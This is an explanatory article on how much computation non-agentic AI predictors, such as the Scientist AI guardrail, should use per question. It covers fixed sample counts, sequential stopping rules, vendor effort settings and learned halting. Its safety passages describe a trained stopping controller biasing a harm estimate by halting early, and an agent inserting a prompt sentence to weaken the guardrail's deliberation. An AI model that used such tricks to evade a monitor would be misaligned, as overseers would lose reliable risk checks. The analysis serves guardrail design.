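# Fixed and learned inference budgets in non-agentic AI designs

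## The choice of how much to compute in a non-agentic predictor

An inference budget is the amount of computation that a trained AI system may use on one question. Engineers measure it in neural network layers, reasoning steps, samples, or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). The budget is externally fixed if the architecture, hand-written code or a human operator sets it. In learned allocation, a trained component determines how much computation a question receives, or which computation. The distinction matters especially for non-agentic AI, meaning systems designed to answer questions without pursuing goals, because choosing what to compute next resembles choosing what to do next, and the designers of such systems do not want the trained network to choose actions at all.

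A predictor might screen the actions of an AI agent that looks after a company's servers. The agent proposes to delete an old backup, and the predictor has to return the probability that the deletion destroys data the company still needs. Company policy blocks any action with more than a 1 percent probability of harm. A forward pass, which is one run of the neural network from input to output, returns 0.8 percent, so the deletion goes ahead. But the predictor could also work out how likely it is that another copy of the data exists. If it gives a second copy a probability of 95 percent, and the risk of harm is 0.1 percent with a copy and 25 percent without one, the weighted average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 25, or about 1.3 percent, and the policy blocks the deletion.

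A real case has many uncertain points like the second copy, with too many combinations to check them all, so a predictor has to sample them at random and average the results. The number of samples then affects the answer. With ten samples in this invented example, there is a 60 percent chance that the missing copy never appears in the samples, and the estimate is then 0.1 percent. With a thousand, the estimate exceeds the 1 percent threshold about 98 percent of the time. Something has to determine whether the predictor answers after one forward pass or continues to a thousand samples.

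### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a design for a non-agentic predictor by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation LawZero. One intended use is as a guardrail that screens the actions of other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) bases the design on the view that three properties make a system an agent, each a matter of degree: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom in using them. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

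Goal-directedness is the property that matters most for inference budgets. Other things being equal, a goal-directed system "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit the observed data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its engineers arbitrarily give one class twice the weight of another. Bengio and colleagues hold that goal-directedness is one of three properties an AI system needs to pose a serious danger of escaping human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the risk. Their design removes goal-directedness and limits the system's affordances to computing probabilities.

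In place of a goal, the designers give the system a target that a prior and the data determine: the Bayesian posterior. Each theory about the world gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it assigns to the observed data. The prior falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so short theories start ahead. An ideal reasoner would answer a question by averaging the answers of all theories by weight:

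P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) · P(T | x, D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D is the data, and the sum runs over every theory T.

No computer can carry out this sum for a rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues give the example that it may be easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but much harder to estimate how likely rain is if the grass is wet, because the calculation has to weigh every other cause, including a sprinkler that nobody mentioned. Thirty unmentioned yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. The designers therefore train a neural network to approximate the result, so that most of the computation happens during training instead of when a question is asked. The approximation has an error that more computation would reduce, which they call "computational uncertainty" to distinguish it from ignorance due to missing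 data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design. Its core is the Predictor, a function that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. The Predictor is stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query and it has no writable memory that lasts between queries. A stopping rule can control the budget by deciding, from the results so far, whether to compute further or answer. The rule needs only a running tally within the current query, so a stateless design can use either a hand-written rule or a trained one.

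The system can answer in two ways, which the designers name after Daniel Kahneman's terms for fast and slow human thinking. In "system 1" mode it returns the network's output directly. In "system 2" mode another trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few intermediate statements relevant to the query. The Predictor supplies their truth values, and the final probability is an average over the sampled statements. For the backup, the Explainer might propose "a second copy exists", and the Predictor would supply the 95 percent and the risk with and without a second copy. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and a good sketch can justify more confidence than the network's first guess. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth", since every probability in the average comes from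 the Predictor.

The designers also restrict how the Predictor learns. Under consequence-invariant training, no signal may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A symmetry requirement on the training objective states this rule formally. Engineers train the network on a fixed dataset and choose among its versions using measures derived from that dataset. Keeping the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release would break the rule, because forecasts can influence the events they predict. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including the harm an action would cause. Observations made after release can enter the dataset of a later training run as ordinary evidence.

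### Run-time computation in the design

A network of finite size cannot compute the most accurate answer to every query in a forward pass, and its immediate output, like human intuition, is sometimes incoherent and open to manipulation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues therefore suggested adding a "variable-time component" that would use run time to produce explanations, arguments and proofs. They would train it to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty about the particular question. They also suggested using the extra time to defend against prompts crafted to slip a harmful request past the guardrail. The system could generate explanations on the spot and revise its estimate at the weak point. Such a component is adaptive because the amount of computation it uses varies with the question. Bengio and colleagues did not specify whether a programmer, an operator or the trained component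 itself would set the time.

The 2026 paper describes more exactly what the extra computation consists of, but is hardly more exact about its amount. The Explainer proposes a "small set" of statements and can propose several such sets to average over. Bengio and colleagues don't specify the size of a set, the number of sets, or a rule for when to stop sampling. When a query involves somebody's claim, though, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true.

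The design leaves open how to set the number of samples for each question, though some of its provisions are relevant. A layer of code called the scaffold makes the calls to the Predictor and releases or withholds its answers, and every selection in that layer must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. A sample count written into the scaffold would presumably pass. The appendix, which covers tools such as databases and simulations, states that any learned component that selects tool calls should be judged by improvement in the training objective, not by its effect on the world. It does not extend this to the number of samples, although a trained stopping rule would seem to call for the same treatment. A fixed thousand samples for every question would fit the design, as would a hand-written or trained stopping rule.

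The Explainer is a trained component, and its proposals determine what the samples are about, so training influences which computation a question receives. Even if an operator fixes the number of samples at a thousand, none of them will examine the possibility that no second copy exists unless the Explainer raises it. By the definition given above, the "system 2" mode therefore already includes some learned allocation, whatever rule is eventually chosen for the number of samples.

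A designer can also keep the budget small and compensate by being more cautious. Bengio and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the estimated probability of harm and using a stricter threshold where the interval is wide. The company in the example might then block the deletion at an estimate of 0.8 percent, because the interval reaches up to 2 percent. This blocks harmful deletions, but also harmless ones that further computation might have distinguished from them.

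### Metalevel control and the value of computation

Computer scientists worked out a theory of such choices decades before the Scientist AI. In the form that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it in 1991, the theory separates the computations that bear on a question from the choice among those computations. Metalevel control is that choice: it selects which computation to do next, or when to stop, from an estimate of what the computation is worth. The estimate is the value of computation, the expected improvement in the answer minus the cost of getting it. For a single further computation c, a simple version reads:

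VOC(c) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b is the system's current beliefs, b′ is its beliefs after the computation, and U is the quality of the best answer that a set of beliefs supports. Nobody knows the result of a computation before running it, so the formula takes an expectation, E, over the possible results. The controller runs the computation with the highest value and stops when none has a positive value. A fuller version also counts the value of later computations that the current one makes worthwhile.

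The value of further computation depends largely on what U measures. If U measures only whether the company makes the right decision about the backup, another hundred samples are not worth computing when the estimate is 40 percent, because they may shift it by a few points but the company will block the deletion anyway. At an estimate of 1.1 percent, the same hundred samples could reverse the decision. If U instead measures the accuracy of the probability itself, refinement has some value in both cases, whatever the company does with the number. The training that Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 roughly resembles this second version, since it treats reduced uncertainty as the gain and limits computation by preferring short explanations.

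The early applications tied the value of computation to action. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined an "expected value of computation" for choosing among inference strategies and discussed its use in a high-stakes medical domain. They wanted a "computational agent" to control its effort on a problem "before taking action in the world or turning to another problem". A doctor's time and a patient's condition give such a system good reason to stop computing, but they also make the calculation depend on outcomes in the world from the start.

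Exact metalevel control, like exact inference, requires too much computation. To find the most valuable computation, a controller would have to consider every possible result of every computation and all the computations that might follow. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes optimal selection as intractable and offers a learning algorithm that approximates it. A designer who wants metalevel control therefore has to use an approximation, either written by hand or trained.

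### Whether choosing computations makes a system an agent

The formula for the value of computation has the same form as the standard rule for rational action, with "action" in place of "computation" and "utility" in place of "quality of the answer". Under that rule, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility after subtracting any penalty for acting. Researchers use this similarity to train a policy for computing by reinforcement learning. They treat computing as a sequence of decisions in which each computation incurs a small penalty and stopping earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. A network that learns to allocate its own computation in this way learns to estimate rewards, compare options and accept a penalty now for a gain later, all of which a planner also needs to do. The concern is that designers who ask for a better estimate of harm will train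 a small agent inside the predictor, and that the agent will come to use these skills for something other than the estimate.

A system can choose its computations for their expected value and still not be goal-directed under the 2025 definition, which treats goal-directedness as a preference about the environment. A controller that takes another hundred samples does so to get a more accurate probability, and the quantity it maximises does not include what happens to the backup. The samples also affect the world outside the machine only through the answer.

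The reply works for some choices of U but not others. If U measures how close the answer comes to the posterior for a fixed dataset, later events cannot change the score. If U measures how well forecasts match later events, the controller can gain by making those events easier to forecast. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that a system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable. If U measures the value of the company's decisions, the budget introduces a preference about the world into the predictor.

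A controller could act on such a preference because choosing when to stop sampling can change the answer. Suppose a trained controller favours deleting the backup and may stop after any sample. The first sample has a 95 percent chance of including a second copy. If it does, the controller can stop there and report a risk of 0.1 percent without falsifying anything. Consequence-invariant training would not reward this behaviour, and the provision on tool calls, if the designers extended it to sampling, would rule out training a controller towards it. But both are conditions on training, so an operator would still have to trust that the trained controller had learned to seek only accuracy.

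If the budget is fixed externally, the operator does not have to trust the predictor to choose how much to compute. Bengio and colleagues suggest that scarce computation may also put theories with hidden agendas at a disadvantage. Whether designers should fix the budget depends on how much accuracy they would lose, and how much computation they would waste on easy questions, compared with learned allocation. It also depends on whether a fixed budget removes decisions about computation from the system or whether those decisions continue inside the network, where no operator set them.

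## Budgets set from outside: depth, sample counts, stopping rules and operator limits

Four arrangements set an inference budget without leaving it to a trained component. They differ in who decides, when, and on what information.

| Budget | Who decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth: every forward pass runs through the same number of layers | The engineers who design the network | Before training | Nothing about the question |
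| Fixed sample count: every question receives the same number of samples | The programmer who writes the sampling code | Before any question arrives | The error that users can tolerate, but nothing about the question |
| Hand-written stopping rule: code checks the results after each sample and stops once they meet a stated condition | The programmer chooses the condition, and the results determine when it holds | The condition beforehand, the stopping point during the computation | The results so far on this question |
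| Operator-set limit: a ceiling or a level for one request or for many | The person or company that runs the system | When configuring the system or sending a request | Whatever the operator knows about the question, the cost and the deadline |

A single system can combine these budgets. For example, a predictor could run a network of fixed depth and draw samples until it meets a stopping rule or reaches a limit set by the operator.

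Adaptive and learned are separate properties of a budget, though people often conflate them. A budget is adaptive if the amount of computation varies with the question, and learned if a trained component determines the amount. A rule that stops once ten samples in a row agree is adaptive, because easy questions end sooner, but it is not learned, because a programmer chose the number ten. Less often, a budget is learned but not adaptive, as when an optimisation algorithm tries various sample counts on a training set and selects 200 for every question. A budget of a thousand samples written into the code is neither, while a budget is both if a language model determines when to stop its own reasoning. An externally fixed budget can be adaptive because "fixed" refers to who sets the rule, so a designer who rejects learned allocation can still use more computation on some questions than on others.

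### Fixed depth

A network with 80 layers applies all 80 whether the question is the sum of two and two or the truth of a mathematical conjecture. The Scientist AI's "system 1" mode works this way. A longer question takes more arithmetic, because the network processes every token, but it does not increase the serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each needs the result of the one before. The number of layers determines the serial depth of a single forward pass, and this limits what the network can compute in one pass, however long it is trained.

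Fixed depth limits the computation on a question only if the number of passes is also limited. A language model that writes out its reasoning performs one forward pass per token, and each new token becomes input to the next pass. An 80-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform 80,000 layer computations in sequence, so whoever controls the number of tokens controls most of the budget.

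### How many samples a fixed count needs

A programmer can calculate a fixed sample count in advance from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose that the samples are independent, that each returns a number between 0 and 1, and that p is the average that infinitely many of them would give. The probability that the average of N samples, p̂, misses p by e or more then satisfies:

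P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2Ne²)

The programmer sets the right-hand side equal to d, the failure probability that users can accept, and solves for N:

N = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.689, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 738 samples. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, because N grows with the square of 1/e. Reducing the failure probability to 0.001 at the original error adds far fewer samples, for a total of 1,521.

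Every question, easy or hard, gets 738 samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any p, so N has to be large enough for the worst case, a yes-or-no question where the samples split evenly. Even in that case, the usual normal approximation gives about 385. If only 1 percent of the samples come out "yes", 20 samples are enough to get within five percentage points with the same reliability, but a programmer who fixes the count beforehand doesn't know which kind of question will arrive.

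In the example of the guardrail and the backup, a margin of five percentage points is useless because the company blocks anything above a 1 percent risk. The exact risk was 1.345 percent, so an estimate that is 0.345 points too low lets the deletion go ahead. The samples range from 0.1 to 25 percent, and Hoeffding's inequality, adjusted to that range, gives a required count of about 9,600 for the usual 5 percent failure probability. Yet a thousand samples give the right verdict about 98 percent of the time, because 19 in 20 are identical and the average varies much less than the inequality allows for. A fixed count with a guarantee can therefore be almost ten times larger than necessary, even for a close decision.

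The guarantee also covers only sampling error. The average p is the value the trained network would reach with unlimited samples, and it may differ from the Bayesian posterior.

### Wald's sequential test

The classic hand-written stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, when weapons testers wanted to reach a verdict with fewer trials. The test is used to decide between two hypotheses, and sampling stops as soon as the results favour one strongly enough.

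Suppose an AI agent proposes a software update and the predictor has to use simulated runs to find out whether the update slows the company's servers. Response times average 500 milliseconds if the update is harmless and 520 if it slows the servers. The standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, so the means are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The company accepts a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

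After each run, the test scores the result by taking the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. For normally distributed times with these numbers, the score is 0.002 × (t − 510), where t is the response time in milliseconds. A run of 560 milliseconds scores +0.10 and a run of 450 scores −0.12. The test adds up the scores. If the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, the test accepts the hypothesis that the update is slow. If the total falls to −2.94, it accepts the hypothesis that the update is harmless. Between those limits, the test continues with another run.

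The number 19 comes from the permitted error rates. Any series of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least 19 times as probable with a slow update as with a harmless one, so a harmless update reaches the threshold at most one nineteenth as often as a slow one. This keeps false alarms to about 5 percent.

Wald's approximation for the average number of runs divides the average final total by the average amount each run adds. With a slow update, the total ends at about +2.94 in 95 percent of cases and at about −2.94 in the other 5 percent, for an average of 2.65. Each run adds 0.02 on average, since a slow update's mean time is 10 milliseconds above 510. Dividing 2.65 by 0.02 gives about 132 runs, and by symmetry a harmless update takes the same number. The true average is several runs higher because the total usually overshoots the threshold a little. A test with a fixed number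 of runs needs the two means to be 2 × 1.645 standard errors apart, so 0.2 × √N = 3.29 and N is about 271.

The sequential test thus needs about half as many runs, and Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average under either hypothesis. The saving is much larger on easy questions. If the update actually raises the mean to 600 milliseconds, the test stops after about 17 runs. Chance can also prolong the test, and roughly one in ten takes more than 271 runs. If the true mean is 510 milliseconds, exactly between the hypotheses, the average rises to about 217. The rule sets no maximum number of runs, so a programmer would normally add one.

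The test requires no training. A programmer chooses the two hypotheses and the error rates in advance, and the code only keeps a running total. For an arbitrary question in natural language, choosing the hypotheses may be the hard part.

### Stopping when the estimate looks good

Wald's thresholds account for the test checking the results after every run. If a programmer stops at the first satisfactory estimate without correcting for these repeated checks, the estimate becomes biased.

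Suppose that a predictor's samples come out "yes" half the time, so the correct estimate is 50 percent. A stopping rule ends sampling as soon as "yes" outnumbers "no", or after three samples. Half the time, the first sample is "yes" and the estimate is 100 percent. Otherwise, the rule takes two more samples, and the estimate is 67, 33 or 0 percent with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average estimate is therefore 67 percent, and it would be about 79 percent without the three-sample limit. The estimate is biased because the rule stops when "yes" is ahead and continues when it is not, even though each sample is unbiased and the rule has no trained part that could favour one answer.

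Significance tests have the same weakness. If a programmer applies an ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first alarm, the overall false-alarm rate is about 19 percent. It rises to about 37 percent with a hundred batches, and with no limit on batches a false alarm is certain eventually.

A full Bayesian calculation is less exposed to this problem. Deciding to stop doesn't change how probable each hypothesis made the samples already drawn, so a posterior computed from the correct prior stays calibrated on average across questions. But the Scientist AI's "system 2" answer is a plain average over sampled statements, which doesn't have this protection.

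The remedy is a confidence sequence, an idea that Herbert Robbins and colleagues developed in the 1960s. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value with 95 percent probability at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with 95 percent probability all of these intervals contain the true value. This guarantee is called "anytime-valid" because it still covers the current interval if the code stops after any sample, for any reason.

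Hoeffding's inequality yields a simple version. The programmer divides the failure probability d among all possible sample sizes and gives size n the share d/(n(n + 1)). These shares add up to d, however long the sampling continues. The interval after n samples then extends this far on either side of the average:

e(n) = √( ln(2n(n + 1)/d) / (2n) )

With d = 0.05, the interval after a single sample covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so a lucky first sample proves nothing. Suppose the question is whether a probability lies above or below 50 percent. If the running average stays near 90 percent, the interval excludes 50 percent after 34 samples. If the average stays near 55 percent, that takes about 4,060. A count fixed in advance for the harder case would be 738. Compared with that fixed count, stopping as soon as the interval excludes 50 percent takes 95 percent fewer samples on the easy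 question but more than five times as many on the hard one. Statisticians have since found narrower sequences of intervals that reduce the number of extra samples.

The average at the stopping point can still be biased, since the guarantee covers only the interval. A guardrail should therefore compare its threshold with the interval's upper end. Bengio and colleagues recommend an interval for the probability of harm. If a stopping rule determines the number of samples, that interval would have to come from a confidence sequence or another method that accounts for the rule.

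### Voting and budget forcing in language models

Engineers apply the same ideas to language models. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers a question many times, with a different chain of reasoning each time. Code outside the model counts the final answers and returns the most common one. If the code always collects 40 answers, the sample count is fixed.

The simplest stopping rule ends a vote once one answer has 21 of 40 votes, because no other answer can then overtake it. If the model gives the same answer 90 percent of the time, that happens after about 23 votes. Wald's test can stop sooner. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the programmer wants to identify the more common one when the model favours it by 60 to 40. Each vote changes the log-likelihood ratio by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the threshold of 2.94 for a 5 percent error rate corresponds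 to a lead of eight votes. Stopping at that lead takes 37 votes on average and picks the less common answer in under 4 percent of cases, while a fixed vote with a 5 percent error rate needs about 65. If the model gives one answer 95 percent of the time, the same rule stops after about nine votes.

Like Hoeffding's bound, voting addresses only random variation. If the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

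Budget forcing, which Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced under that name in 2025, controls the length of a single chain of thought. A reasoning model normally writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends it, then the answer. In budget forcing, code outside the model counts the reasoning tokens. When the count reaches a maximum, the code inserts the end marker, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has so far. If the model produces the marker before the count reaches a minimum, the code replaces it with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning, often by checking its earlier steps.

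The closer together the two limits are, the more control they give over the length of reasoning. If the minimum equals the maximum, every question receives the same number of reasoning tokens. If there is only a maximum, the trained model determines the length of every chain that ends before reaching it, so the allocation is learned but capped externally. In both cases, the model also determines the content of the reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" prolongs the reasoning without specifying which step to recheck.

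Budget forcing requires access to the model's output while the model is still reasoning. A company that runs its own model has that access, but a customer of a commercial service often doesn't.

### Operator limits in deployed systems

Most companies use language models through a developer's interface and can adjust only the settings it offers. At Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, the hard token limit applies to total output. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes `max_tokens`, which counts reasoning and answer together and which Claude models never exceed. OpenAI's equivalent is `max_output_tokens`.

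These ceilings are cruder than budget forcing because they end the whole response, instead of ending the reasoning and leaving room for an answer. An OpenAI model can reach the ceiling before it produces any visible text, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. The right ceiling is also hard to guess. OpenAI reports that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Anthropic applies the ceiling to each request separately, so it does not limit the total for a task with several tool calls.

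In 2025, Anthropic and Google also let operators set a token budget for reasoning alone. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains how to set one on the Claude models that still allow it, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. Google introduced a similar setting with its Gemini 2.5 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Neither budget is a strict limit. Anthropic calls its budget a target, and Claude may stop reasoning well before reaching it. Google warns that Gemini might exceed its budget or fall short of it. Anthropic's interface writes the budget into the prompt, so the trained model receives the number as input.

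Newer models from Google and Anthropic replace the numeric budget with a level of effort. Google made the change with Gemini 3 in November 2025, when it published *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* for developers, and Google Cloud describes the levels as a simplification of the earlier budgets. Anthropic followed in 2026. Its *Effort* lists five levels and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also use levels.

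| Developer | Models | Reasoning budget in tokens | Effort levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 models up to 4.5 | Accepted as a target | Only on Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Accepted, but deprecated | Low, medium, high, max |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.7 and later | Rejected with an error | Low to max |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Accepted as guidance | None |
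| Google | Gemini 3 and later | Accepted for compatibility with older code | From minimal or low to high, depending on the model |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 family | No separate setting | Up to max; the lowest level depends on the model |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | No separate setting | Low to high; also xhigh from Grok 4.6 |

Within a level, the model determines how much to reason. At every level, OpenAI's models use more tokens for complex tasks than for simple ones. Claude can answer without separate reasoning at any level, and even at the highest it can do so when a request only processes the result of a tool call. By default, Gemini models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request.

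On several leading models, operators can no longer set the reasoning budget to zero. Anthropic keeps adaptive reasoning always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning effort. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in the documentation for its evaluation software that operators cannot disable reasoning on Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7. Smaller models are more flexible. For example, operators can turn reasoning off in Claude Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest levels.

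Since 2025, Anthropic and Google have moved from numerical budgets to effort levels and let their trained models decide more of the allocation, while OpenAI never offered a numerical budget for reasoning. Operators lost less control than the change suggests, because the numerical budgets weren't binding either. The larger change at Anthropic is that newer models may skip reasoning on easy requests, whereas Claude reasons on every request when given a numerical budget. Anthropic still recommends numerical budgets for work that requires predictable response times or precise control over reasoning costs.

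Cost is a major reason for such settings. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) linked the model's effort setting to business customers' growing concern about AI bills. A customer who mostly wants a smaller bill has little reason to object if the model saves tokens on easy requests. Saving tokens this way is riskier for the operator of a guardrail, because a request that looks easy may be dangerous.

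xAI's Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent comes closer to an externally fixed count. According to xAI, its effort setting controls whether 4 or 16 agents work on a request. The operator therefore sets the exact number of agents, but not how much each one computes.

Anthropic also offers an advisory limit for whole tasks, described in *Task budgets*. The operator sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to a message, including tool calls and their results, and the interface inserts a countdown into the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a security audit starts with 100,000 tokens and finishes with about 81,000 left. Claude uses the countdown to pace its work and to finish with a summary instead of breaking off in the middle, but it may exceed the budget if stopping would disrupt an action. Among these settings, this one most resembles metalevel control, since the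 trained model considers the remaining budget when choosing its next step.

Claude receives its effort level in the prompt, as it did the older token budgets, and other text in the prompt can also change how much it reasons. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it, although the second sentence does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. A guardrail's prompt would include text from the agent whose actions it screens, so an agent that proposes to delete a backup could presumably add the second sentence to its explanation and reduce the computation behind the verdict. A sample count set in the code does not change with the wording of the question.

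## Learned allocation of computation

A sample count set in the code stays the same when a question is unexpectedly hard. A hand-written stopping rule can respond to difficulty, but only if a programmer can specify in advance which results justify stopping. In learned allocation, a trained component, often a very small one, makes this decision. It takes the question or the network's intermediate results as input and outputs a score or a choice. Engineers still determine what the output controls, what training rewards, and how much computation is allowed.

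### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the design that many later ones build on. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same layers to a state, a list of numbers that holds its work so far. It normally updates the state once for each input, but with Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) it can do so several times before moving on. After each update, an extra unit computes a halting score between 0 and 1 from the state. The network stops updating the state for that input when the scores add up to at least 0.99.

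The network returns a weighted average of the outputs from all its updates. Each output's weight is its halting score, except that the last output's weight is whatever brings the total to 1.

Suppose a predictor with ACT estimates the risk of deleting the backup, and its halting scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The running total is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, so the network stops after the fourth update and gives the fourth estimate the remainder, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, as its weight. If the four estimates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 percent, the network returns their weighted average, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.16 percent. This is high enough to block the deletion, although it is lower than the network's latest estimate.

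Without some pressure to stop, training would favour as many updates as possible. Graves therefore added a "ponder cost" to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction loss + τ(N + R)

Here N is the number of updates, R is the remainder, and τ is a weight that the engineer chooses. The example has a ponder cost of 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, which adds 0.044 to the loss if τ is 0.01.

The formula includes the remainder because N alone provides no useful gradient. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the network, is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A slight change in a halting score normally leaves N at 4, but an increase of 0.01 in any of the first three scores reduces R by 0.01. Repeated increases eventually push the running total over the threshold one update earlier. *Adaptive Computation with Elastic Input Sequence* (Xue, Likhosherstov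 and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a roundabout way to minimise N.

The prediction loss also affects the scores. For every update before the last, the gradient compares that update's output with the final one. If the final output is better by enough to outweigh τ, training lowers the earlier score, and the network tends to compute for longer. The comparison covers only updates the network has performed, so if the network stops after four, training does not test whether a fifth would have helped.

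The engineer controls the trade-off between accuracy and computation through τ, but the number of updates is very sensitive to it. Graves searched values from 0.0001 to 1 on his synthetic tasks and trained 20 networks for each. He suggested that τ could be chosen in a more principled way if the costs of computation and errors were known in the same unit. In most experiments he also capped updates at 100 per input, and the trained networks stayed far below that limit.

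### Probabilistic versions of the ponder cost

The ponder cost jumps when N changes, but Graves ignored these jumps by treating N as constant when calculating the gradient. If the third score in the example rises from 0.3 towards 0.69, the cost falls smoothly from 4.4 towards 4.01. At 0.69 the running total reaches 0.99 after three updates, so N drops to 3, the remainder becomes 0.7, and the cost drops to 3.7.

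A smoother alternative treats each score as the probability of halting at that update if the network has not halted before. The penalty is then the expected number of updates. Graves tried this too, and found that the networks learned to keep the expected number low while still performing many updates. Suppose that the first score is 0.98, just below the threshold, the next eight are 0, and the tenth is 1. The network performs ten updates, but the expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, so the penalty is only slightly higher than for a single update. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but it still determines the result if its numbers are a thousand times larger than those of the first output.

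Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, kept the expected number of steps but made halting a yes-or-no event, so the network returns the output of the step where it halts. In their prior distribution, the probability of each number of steps, up to a maximum, is a fixed fraction of the probability of the number before it. Training maximises the expected log-probability of the correct answer minus τ times the expected number of steps. With the four scores above and a maximum of four steps, the expected number is 3.12. Raising the third score from 0.689 to 0.69 reduces the expected number by 0.0007, whereas ACT's ponder cost would drop by 0.31.

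A yes-or-no halting decision has no gradient, so Figurnov and his co-authors compared two ways of training it. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, samples halting decisions and makes the successful ones more probable. Its gradient is correct on average but noisy. The Concrete relaxation replaces each yes or no during training with a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. This introduces some bias but keeps the calculation differentiable. In an image classifier with 1,344 separate halting decisions, the gradients from REINFORCE had about a hundred times the variance of those from the relaxation. After training with the relaxation, the halting probabilities were close enough to 0 or 1 that simple code could stop a computation as soon as its halting probability exceeded 0.5.

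Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, also use conditional halting probabilities, but their loss evaluates the prediction at every step separately:

loss = Σ pₙLₙ + β · KL(p ‖ prior)

Here pₙ is the probability of halting at step n, and Lₙ is the prediction loss if the network answers at that step. The KL divergence measures how far the halting distribution departs from a prior with a chosen average number of steps, and β sets its weight. Because the formula averages losses instead of outputs, enlarging a late output provides no advantage.

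The prior discourages long and very short computations so that training explores different lengths, but it constrains the network only weakly. In a test on parity (deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones), the prior averaged ten steps, but the trained network settled at about three. If the network's halting distribution had the same geometric shape as the prior, this difference added only about 0.006 to the loss, since β was 0.01. Guaranteeing a budget therefore requires a separate maximum, which Banino and colleagues impose.

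At inference, PonderNet draws a random number after each step to determine whether to stop, so the same question can receive different amounts of computation on different runs. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) similarly uses a controller with two hidden layers that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs the probability of continuing, within a maximum budget.

### Halting heads in small recursive models

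Recent recursive models solve puzzles such as Sudoku by passing their state through a small network many times. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one with 27 million parameters that revises its answer in rounds called segments. After each segment, a small additional output layer, the halting head, computes two values from the state. The halt value estimates the probability that the current answer is correct. The continue value estimates the probability of a correct answer if the model computes further and then stops at the best point.

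The head learns these values by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the reward that will follow each available action. The training targets after segment m are:

halt target(m) = 1 if the current answer is correct, otherwise 0

continue target(m) = max(halt(m + 1), continue(m + 1))

The head learns the value of continuing from its own estimate one segment later. For example, if it estimates 0.8 for halting and 0.7 for continuing after segment 4, the continue target for segment 3 is 0.8. The model halts when the halt value exceeds the continue value, or when it reaches a limit, which *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as 16 segments. During training, the algorithm sometimes imposes a random minimum number of segments so that the head is also trained on the results of longer computation.

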